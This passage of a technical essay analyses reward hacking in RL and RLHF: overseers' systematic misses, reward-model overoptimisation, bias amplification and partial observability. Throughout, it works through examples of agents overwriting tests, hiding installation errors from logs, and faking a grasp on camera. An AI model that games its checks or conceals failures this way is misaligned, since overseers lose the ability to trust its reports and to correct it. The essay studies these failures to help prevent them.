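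More judgements also reduce random error. If three reviewers each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three overlook the same kind of hack, the majority does too. The essay *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats robustness to systematic error as a separate requirement from sampling enough answers to overcome random noise. People do make systematic errors, partly because of biases such as the one Recchia, Mangat and colleagues examine in *Confirmation Bias*.

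Suppose test overwriting comes in two variants. The overseer misses 2% of the common variant and all of the rare one. The policy tries honestly in 90% of attempts and succeeds in 5% of those. It uses the common variant in 9.5% of attempts and the rare one in 0.5%. The overseer then misses about 7% of all hacks, far below the 52.5% threshold for *V* = *L* = 1.

| Behaviour | Probability | Average rating | Update |
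|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.9 | 0.05 | +0.082 |
| Common variant | 0.095 | −0.96 | −0.087 |
| Rare variant | 0.005 | 1 | +0.005 |

At first, the common variant declines, and with a learning rate of 1 even the rare one falls from 0.5% to 0.47%, because honest attempts get a much larger update. But once the common variant has almost disappeared, the average rating settles near 0.05. Honest attempts can then no longer take probability from a lower-rated behaviour, and each further update shifts probability from them to the rare variant. By the convergence theorem of Mei and colleagues, training converges to the top-rated behaviour, which is now a hack, and by then the overseer misses 100% of hacks.

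The threshold therefore has to hold for each variant the policy can learn, and an average over the hacks seen before training is weak evidence that it does. The usual signs of progress don't help either, because in the example the average rating rises and the overseer catches fewer hacks over time, as would also happen if the agent were becoming honest. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model, whose measured reward rose during training while its correctness fell. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that human reviewers of AI-written research face this problem too, because the mistakes that remain after optimisation tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch.

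A real network may do better than the table suggests. If it learns from the common variant to leave test files alone, it may try the rare variant too seldom for training to reinforce it.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted known errors in an otherwise perfect grader and trained two small language models on decimal arithmetic. With the perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but left the final accuracy about the same. A grader that systematically rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format.

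Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting anything containing "Certainly" did less harm, because the models could add the word to correct working.

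The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses that the grader accepted by limiting it to one side of the correct value. The grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the reward pushed answers consistently too high or too low. By contrast, rare patterns associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before training could amplify them.

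Errors that arise naturally can be less harmful than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that in training on a real but incomplete test suite, the share of wrong programs the suite accepted did not grow, even in a continuation twice as long. Close to half of the mistaken reward still went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable subset of tasks. A weak test suite may let through scattered bugs without giving the policy an easy strategy to exploit, which would explain why the result differs from those with planted errors.

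### Simulated and real evaluators

Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B against two real evaluators, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a larger language model acting as a judge. Most runs still ended in hacking. The simulated evaluators with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real evaluators of similar or higher accuracy.

Accuracy, however, counts both misses and false accusations, and the evaluators made them in different proportions. The table extends the expected-reward calculation to all four, using the real evaluators' error rates before training and an honest success rate of 35%.

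| Evaluator | Accuracy | Hacks missed | Honest work accused | Reward for hacking | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated | 70% | 30% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 86% | 33% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 49% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Both real evaluators missed enough hacks to give hacking an advantage even if their errors had been random, although with the judge the advantage was tiny. Their failure to stop hacking therefore does not prove that systematic errors were to blame. The 70% evaluator is better evidence, because it gave hacking an advantage of 0.75, compared with 0.04 for the judge, yet suppressed hacking at least as well. Average error rates cannot explain that result. Wong and colleagues conclude that training can exploit the real evaluators' systematic errors, and that robustness may matter more than accuracy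 measured beforehand. Their evidence comes from one small model and automated evaluators, so it does not show how a human overseer would fare.

### Measured error rates and spot checks

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared automated judges with expert labels on agent trajectories. On average, the judges based on language models accepted 12.4% of failed attempts at tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% of failed attempts at tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Ordinary failures are not hacks, so these figures are only a rough guide to *m*. A miss rate of 12.4% would be low enough to deter hacking if the penalty were substantial. With no penalty, the agent would get more reward on average by hacking any task where its honest attempts succeed less than 12.4% of the time.

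The judges also accepted more failures from stronger agents, so an error rate measured on one model may be too low for its successor. The error rate may also vary with the kind of misconduct. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted the expected answer into runs that an automated detector had cleared. The share of these runs that the detector then flagged depended heavily on how they had inserted the answer.

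Random spot checks can reduce the incentive to use a hack that the overseer always misses. If a more careful reviewer checks a random fraction *a* of attempts and recognises the hack every time, the miss rate for that hack falls from 1 to 1 − *a*. With *V* = 1 and *p* = 0.05, the reviewer has to check more than 47.5% of attempts to remove the incentive if the penalty for a detected hack is 1, but only more than 9.5% if the penalty is 9.

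Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by switching to the perfect grader at regular intervals. Using it every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but runs that would otherwise have collapsed needed it every second step. Their grader withheld the reward for a wrong answer but added no penalty. A heavy penalty would reduce the number of checks needed but make each false accusation more harmful. A checker who shares the overseer's blind spot would not help, whatever the penalty.

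## When a learned reward model answers in the overseer's place

Even if the overseer rates every hack below honest work, the reward in RLHF comes from the reward model, which may give a high score to a hack that the overseer would reject.

### How an unseen hack earns a high score

A very simple reward model for the coding agent might add one number to an attempt's score if the tests pass and another if the agent edited the test files. Early in training the agent never edits them, so the overseer only ever compares repairs with reports of failure, and chooses the repair 95% of the time. Fitting the model to these choices sets the first number to about 3 but leaves the second undetermined, because every value of it predicts the choices equally well. Fitting procedures usually penalise large values, so the second number stays at zero.

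When the agent first overwrites the tests, the attempt scores 3, the same as a repair. On a bug the agent can't fix, an honest report scores 0, so training reinforces the overwrite. If the overseer had compared overwrites with reports and chosen the report 95% of the time, the second number would have been near −6 and the overwrite would have scored −3. Real reward models have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so many scoring rules fit the same comparisons but differ elsewhere.

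The policy then searches for behaviour with high scores, which makes errors matter more than they would in a random sample. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with a mild case, in which the score is the true value plus an independent random error. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected true value of an attempt with score *s* is

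$$s \times \frac{\text{Var(true value)}}{\text{Var(true value)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

With equal variances, an attempt that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1. As with random grading errors, the differences shrink, but a higher score still means a better attempt on average.

The true value can fall only if the reward model's score diverges from it as the policy moves away from the behaviour in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues give length as an example, having seen policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. If longer answers were better in every comparison, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

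### Fresh and frozen feedback

Christiano and colleagues saw the problem in 2017, when they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. A program compared the clips by the game's real score, so no label was wrong, but the reward model still captured only part of that score. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

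In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested frozen reward models under more favourable conditions. They trained agents on nine games with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. For each game, they then stopped updating the reward model from the best run that used program-generated comparisons and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

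A new agent trained on a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside their reward model, even though a finished model should make a game easier to learn. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its real score collapsed. One agent had already succeeded with each frozen model, so a good result with one agent doesn't show that a reward model is safe for the next. The new agent probably reached behaviour that the first agent's comparisons had never covered.

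Ibarz and colleagues trace some of the loopholes to timing. Each clip lasted about 1.7 seconds, and the reward models learned only roughly when points arrived. In some games, an agent could exploit this imprecision. Comparisons also give little information about the size of a difference in reward, since rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100.

The researchers found no persistent reward hacking as long as new comparisons kept arriving. In Pong and Breakout, however, the human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. More comparisons from the same people would not have fixed this, because the reward model had learned their preference correctly.

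### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimised against a fixed reward model before its true performance falls. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human overseer. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model's score is the truth by definition in this experiment, any loss comes from the learned copy and not from the overseer.

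They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. For both they measured the distance *d* from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, the same quantity that the standard training objective penalises. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

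$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(g - h\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(g - h\log d)$$

Here *g* describes the early gain and *h* describes the harm that builds up with distance. Both values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and confirmed it at *n* = 60,000.

Under both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the learned model's score keeps rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *g*/(2*h*), and the gain is zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e<sup>*g*/*h* − 1</sup>, and the gain is zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that, the policy's gold score is lower than it was before training.

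One question in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten samples, the smaller model's highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris, which the smaller model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the top answer, about a pothole, was good again. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

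More data and larger reward models both helped. But below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not overoptimise faster, though this comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may break down for systems able to deliberately manipulate the reward model.

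Later work has mostly extended the curve. Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. Overoptimization therefore persists without a separate reward model, because the policy still has to extrapolate from the same comparisons. It also persisted after correcting for answer length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats how far a policy may move as a budget to be set by the number of comparisons, because the location of the peak must depend on how much data the reward model has learned from.

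### Accuracy on the current policy

A natural reply is that regular new comparisons are enough, because the reward model need only be accurate on what the policy currently does. A policy-gradient update to a behaviour is proportional to that behaviour's probability, so a wrong score for something the policy never does has no effect. On this view, once a hack starts to appear, the overseer will see some examples and rank them below honest work, and the next fit of the reward model will correct the score.

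Whether the overseer sees a hack before it dominates depends on how quickly the hack spreads compared with how quickly labels arrive. Suppose a policy chooses once between an honest behaviour and a hack that the reward model wrongly rates 1 point higher. With a learning rate of 1, a hack that starts at 1% of attempts needs about 50 updates to reach 10%, but only about eight more to pass 50%. If the overseer compares 100 random pairs every 20 updates, the hack is still below 2% at the first round, and about three of the 200 attempts are hacks. If a round comes every 60 updates, most attempts are hacks before the overseer sees any.

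A late correction also takes longer to work. Suppose the hack has reached 99.9% of attempts when the corrected scores arrive, and honest work now scores 1 point higher. It then takes about 500 updates for half the attempts to be honest again, because the policy so rarely does honest work that training has little to reinforce. Most random pairs also compare two hacks, so they don't show how the overseer ranks hacks against honest work.

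Three examples would be enough to correct the two-number reward model. A large network may need many more. Gao and colleagues found a threshold of 2,000 comparisons, but that was for learning the overseer's preferences from scratch, which is harder than correcting one mistake.

The schedule that Ibarz and colleagues used gives an idea of the rates that worked in practice. They divided training into 500 rounds of 100,000 steps and held the reward model fixed during each. After an initial batch of 500 comparisons, their formula implies about 50 new ones per round at first and about five by the end. Five comparisons show ten clips, so a hack that occupies 1% of clips has about a 10% chance of appearing among them, and one that occupies 10% has a 65% chance. With human annotators, labels arrived only about every six hours, and the agent took 1.2 million steps in between.

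This was still often enough to prevent lasting hacks in Atari games, which is real evidence for the reply. But Ibarz and colleagues also saw the game score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors. The reply is about the result of training, and it gives little assurance about what the agent does before then. In a game, the agent only loses points during a temporary drop, but a coding agent that exploits a loophole between rounds could delete a customer's data.

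Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of new labels from their curve. If *k* equal rounds, each with a newly fitted reward model, together cover the distance *d*, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(g - h\log d + h\log k)$$

Two rounds covering the distance at which a single reward model has lost all its gain would end with a gain almost twice that model's peak. But the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, *k*, so going from two rounds to four adds no more than going from one to two. The estimate also assumes that *g* and *h* stay constant, so each new reward model has to be as good for the current policy as the first was for the original one. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, and they did not test it.

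It would help to use scarce comparisons where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models and chose pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from choosing pairs this way. Disagreement is an unreliable sign of error because separate models can make the same mistake. For example, three copies of the two-number model would all leave the number for edited test files at zero and would all give an overwrite 3.

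### Staying close to the starting policy

The KL penalty in the standard objective tries to stop the policy from reaching behaviour that the reward model has never seen. The best policy under that objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer *y* by an exponential factor:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward model scores an overwrite 3 points above the only other behaviour, and the starting policy overwrites once in 1,000 attempts. With β = 1, the odds of an overwrite rise by a factor of about 20, so the trained policy overwrites in 2% of attempts. With β = 0.3, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so it overwrites in 96% of attempts.

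A strong penalty restrains honest improvement just as much. If a correct repair had started at one in 1,000 attempts with the same lead in score, β = 1 would also have held it to 2%. The penalty also does little against a hack that was common from the start. If the starting policy overwrites in 30% of attempts, the same lead with β = 1 raises that to about 90%.

The penalty is also an average over requests. If a policy learns to always overwrite the tests on 1% of requests, where it used to do so once in 1,000 attempts, and behaves as before on the rest, its average KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.07. Choosing the best of 16 answers produces a divergence of about 1.8. As Gao and colleagues point out, a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

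In their experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and changing the penalty's strength did not measurably improve the score at a given distance. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not direct the policy towards better behaviour.

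### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, look for the reward model's mistakes before the agent acts on them. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories from random behaviour, and train a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions.
2. Use that model to construct imaginary trajectories of four kinds: those on which several reward models disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled.
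3. Ask the user to mark each step as good, neutral or unsafe, refit the reward models, and repeat until they settle.
4. Deploy an agent that plans with the finished reward model.

The trajectories with the highest predicted reward are meant to expose reward hacking. If the user marks one as bad, the reward model has overrated it and can be corrected before any agent learns the behaviour. In the coding example, the developers might generate transcripts that score as highly as possible, and one of these would probably show an overwritten test file.

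Maximising the score alone could produce trajectories that are impossible or that the user can't interpret, so Reddy and colleagues add a term that favours realistic ones. Giving this term too much weight limits the trajectories to familiar behaviour. In a simple navigation task, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one, while agents trained by earlier methods failed 75% of the time. However, the users were simulated and always understood what they saw. The method also depends on its model of the environment, which would rarely learn from random behaviour what happens when an agent rewrites its own tests.

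### Repairing a hand-written reward

Learning a reward entirely from comparisons discards what the designer already knows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written reward and learns only a correction. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, the overseer compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and the correction is refitted. The reference policy, which may be a simple rule or an older system, doesn't change with training, so the overseer has different behaviour to compare against even when the trained policy always hacks.

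Many different corrections would make the reward agree with the overseer's choices. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 1 for passing tests and 0 otherwise, and the overseer prefers a report of failure to an overwrite. The correction could raise the report to 2 or lower the overwrite to −1. Raising the report would make it score higher than a repair and teach the agent to give up. The method therefore adds two penalties. One keeps the correction near zero on trajectories from pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. The other applies to wrongly ranked pairs and keeps the correction near zero on the trajectory the overseer preferred, so that most of the change falls on the rejected one.

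This approach suits a hand-written reward whose main fault is that it gives too much reward to a few kinds of behaviour, as in most known examples of reward hacking. The weight on both penalties declines over the rounds in case the reward has other faults. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It still finds a hack by training a policy that carries it out, so it belongs in a simulator or sandbox.

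### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for no further comparisons. They assume that the reward used in training has a known correlation ρ with the true one when a reference policy acts. Many possible true rewards satisfy that condition, and their method chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. After rescaling the training reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, they prove that the improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

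$$\rho\,\bar p - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar p^{\,2}}$$

Here p̄ is the new policy's average rescaled reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. For a single choice, χ² is the sum of π(*a*)²/π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*) over all behaviours, minus 1. It is very large when the new policy often does something the reference policy rarely does.

The reference policy is again the one that repairs in 40% of attempts, reports failure in 55% and overwrites in 5%. The true reward is 1 for a repair, 0 for a reported failure and −1 for an overwrite. Under this policy, the reward for passing tests correlates at about 0.68 with the true reward. The three policies below always pass the tests, so they all receive the same test reward. Improvements are in standard deviations of the true reward.

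| Policy | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Always repairs | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| Always overwrites | −2.36 | −2.36 |
| Repairs in 8 of 9 attempts, overwrites in 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The method firmly rejects the policy that always overwrites. But it chooses the third policy, which overwrites more often than the reference policy did, because another possible reward that values overwriting far above repair has the same correlation with the test reward. Keeping repairs and overwrites in their original proportion protects against both possible rewards. A single comparison between a repair and an overwrite would rule out the reward that favors overwriting.

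The guarantee also covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. If that policy never overwrote tests, the correlation would contain no information about overwriting. A strict worst-case policy would then have to avoid overwriting tests, along with every honest solution the reference policy had never tried. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises χ² directly.

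### Biases that come with quality

A comparison records which answer won but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, an ICML paper, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show how a policy's own outputs can make this a problem. They fine-tuned a small language model so that, when a request contained the words "can you", about half its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Nobody altered a label, so this is not tampering in the sense used earlier.

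When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But in 41% of the training pairs, an answer containing "AI" beat one without it, and the reverse happened in only 0.12%. When human volunteers judged the answers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. Training on these comparisons, either through a reward model or directly, raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The same sampling method also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

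The cause resembles the undetermined number in the simple reward model. Suppose the reward model adds one number for quality and another for the keyword. If good answers always contain the keyword and poor ones never do, the comparisons determine only the sum of the two numbers. A sum of 3 could be 3 for quality and 0 for the keyword, or 1.5 for each. In 77% of pairs of similar answers, the trained reward model scored the one with "AI" higher.

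A better reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four trained by other researchers, all of which scored the unbiased answer higher when the content was similar. Choosing the best of several answers still amplified the bias, because most of the policy's good answers were biased. An overseer might rank a good unbiased answer first, a good biased answer second and a poor unbiased answer third. If the policy rarely produces good unbiased answers, the biased answer wins most comparisons, and the overseer's dislike of the bias has little effect. The same could happen with a coding agent if the repairs that worked usually added one vendor's library and its other attempts usually failed.

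Best-of-16 sampling raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33% even when they were only slightly better than unbiased ones, but it did not raise the share when both were about equally good. Training on comparisons from the biased model also had a smaller effect on ordinary models with no built-in link between bias and quality. The keyword's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another.

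Even with fresh comparisons, the bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and training largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then most new pairs contained two biased answers, which diluted the evidence favouring the bias, but answer quality also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist hacking kept the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, again with much smaller gains in quality.

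Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates such links. If it does, one remedy would be to edit the bias out of good answers and have the overseer compare each edited answer with the original. This would correct the reward model, but the results with unbiased reward models suggest that the policy would also need to learn from the edited answers, so that it produces good unbiased work often enough for training to reinforce it.

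## When the overseer sees only what the agent shows

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this as a policy that tricks its evaluators. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

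The evaluators were choosing between images, and the fake grasp looked convincing from the camera's angle. They presumably preferred real grasps, and would probably have ranked the real one first if they had seen a second angle. Premise 2, that the overseer rates every hack below honest work, can therefore fail even when the overseer has the right preferences and the reward model learns their choices perfectly. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake.

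### Judging by appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical model of an overseer with incomplete evidence. Each trajectory *s* has a true return *G*(*s*). The overseer sees only an observation of each state, such as a camera image or a line in a log. From the whole sequence of observations, *O*(*s*), the overseer forms a belief *B*, which assigns a probability to each trajectory that might have produced it. The overseer then rates the trajectory by the average return under that belief:

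$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\bigl(s' \mid O(s)\bigr)\, G(s')$$

The overseer's choices between trajectories follow the usual logistic formula, with *G*<sub>obs</sub> in place of the true return. Standard RLHF assumes the overseer saw everything, so given unlimited comparisons it learns *G*<sub>obs</sub>, up to an added constant, and favours the policy with the highest average *G*<sub>obs</sub>. That average, *J*<sub>obs</sub>, measures how good a policy looks to the overseer, which can differ from its true average return, *J*.

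The model assumes that the overseer calculates expected returns correctly and makes mistakes only because of the random noise in the logistic formula. It also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so the agent cannot simply claim that all went well. These assumptions favour the overseer, and Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to do at least as badly as the modelled one.

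If an overseer knew exactly how the current policy behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, their errors would average to zero and *J*<sub>obs</sub> would equal *J*. But nobody has that knowledge, which is why the overseer watches the agent.

### A failed installation that leaves no trace

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. The overseer reads only the log. By default, the log records either a success or an error. But the agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves nothing. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped after the drivers, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

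Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4. Suppose the overseer dislikes concealment and takes off one more point if the agent hides the failure, which makes the total −5. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent installed only the drivers, or that it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure. If the overseer considers these equally likely, it rates the log 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

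| What happens | What the log contains | True return | Overseer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA succeeded | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error logged | Drivers succeeded, CUDA failed | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | Drivers succeeded | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stops after the drivers | Drivers succeeded | 1 | −2 |

The hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, yet the overseer rates it 2 points above the failure the agent reported. By the logistic formula, the overseer will prefer the hidden failure in 88% of comparisons. An overseer who could see both failures would prefer the hidden one in only 27%.

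If half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed, the agent's three policies have these average values:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the overseer's comparisons favours hiding errors, although logging them is better.

This overseer already assigned a 50% chance to concealment and marked the log down for it, but with these returns, hiding errors stops benefiting the agent only once the overseer thinks concealment is more than 83% likely. More generally, if a hidden failure is worth *r* less than a reported one, the threshold is 5/(5 + *r*). Stronger disapproval of concealment lowers the threshold, to one in three when *r* = 10.

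Once the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors, every silent log means a failure. An overseer who realised this would rate those logs −5, and the agent would do better to report its errors. But the overseer cannot detect this change from the logs alone, because a hidden failure and an early stop look identical there. The overseer would need other evidence, such as the commands the agent ran.

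### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a trajectory as the amount by which its rating exceeds its true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the rating falls short. They average each error over the trajectories a policy produces and compare the policy with a reference policy:

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also looks better to the overseer.
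- A policy shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true value.

Hiding the CUDA errors is deceptive inflation relative to logging them. The overseer overrates each hidden failure by 3 points, so the average overestimation is 1.5 when half the attempts fail. The apparent value rises from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition requires only that the policy systematically produces false beliefs and looks better as a result, whether or not the agent intends this.

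Overjustification means sacrificing real value to correct an overseer's low opinion. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan.

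A suspicious overseer can produce the same effect in the installation example. Suppose only one CUDA installation in ten succeeds, and the overseer is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, but the overseer would rate its silent log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged has an average return of −2.5, which the overseer estimates correctly. Because −2.5 is higher than −4.4, training favours attempting the installation, even though it fails nine times in ten.

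Lang and colleagues prove that training in their model can go wrong only through deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that each state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, any policy that has the highest apparent value but is not truly optimal must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly optimal policy that does not have the highest apparent value.

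The reason is simple bookkeeping. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \text{average overestimation} - \text{average underestimation}$$

The second policy looks better than the first but is worse, so its *J*<sub>obs</sub> − *J* must be larger. This requires higher average overestimation or lower average underestimation. If overestimation is higher, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If underestimation is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because it is also worse.

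The theorem also applies to methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. It does not predict how often the best-looking policy will differ from the best one, or how much worse it will be, because both depend on what the overseer believes and can see.

A second example shows that adjusting the overseer's level of trust may not help at all. The agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the normal log records only errors, so a log without errors means either that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried. A verbose setting produces a log that proves the installation succeeded, but the log is long and the overseer dislikes it.

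With a 50% chance of success, a normal installation is worth 3 on average, a verbose one 2.5, and stopping after Python 1. If the overseer thinks a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, training favours stopping after Python and getting credit for NumPy. Below 30%, it favours the verbose installation. Training never favours the normal installation, however much the overseer trusts a silent log, because stopping after Python produces the same log without the risk of a visible error.

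### Correcting for what the overseer believes

The learning procedure is partly at fault because it treats the overseer's choice between logs as a choice between the events behind them. If the designers knew the overseer's beliefs, they could look for the true returns that would explain the overseer's choices.

This works in the NumPy example. Suppose the overseer sees a silent log, thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation succeeded and a 90% chance that the agent stopped after Python, and rates the log 1.5. Other trajectories show the value of stopping after Python. A visible failure to install NumPy has a return of −1 without Python and 0 with it, so Python is worth 1. If *x* is the return of a successful silent installation, then 0.1*x* + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, which gives the correct value, *x* = 6. In simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning procedure a correct model of the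 overseer's beliefs, and it chose the normal installation whether the overseer's trust was 10% or 90%. Standard RLHF chose the verbose log at 10% and stopping early at 90%.

Modelling the overseer's beliefs correctly does not work for CUDA, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The overseer's choices reveal only the average return across those two cases. If the overseer thinks they are equally likely, a return of 11 for each fits the choices as well as 111 with errors suppressed and −89 with errors logged. A reward model that assigned the second pair of returns would encourage the agent to suppress errors. In the simulation with a 50% success rate and 50% suspicion, training still produced an agent that hid errors, even with the correct beliefs. With a suspicious overseer and a 10% success rate, training produced the best policy, but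 Lang and colleagues attribute that to luck, since the same ambiguity remained.

In general, two sets of returns fit the choices equally well if the difference between them has the same average, under the overseer's beliefs, for every possible observation. If the reward structure allows only differences that are constant across all trajectories, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant, which is enough for training. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove it. Some of the returns that fit the choices can lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF.

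Designers would also have to know the beliefs, which differ between people. Nobody holds a belief about the complete state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that affect their ratings. They also prove that, if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

Showing the overseer more is often simpler. If the log included the agent's commands, the overseer would see the instruction that discards errors and could tell the two silent logs apart. The white lines in the grasping task also showed the overseer more. But long tasks produce more evidence than anyone has time to read.

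### When there is too little time to look

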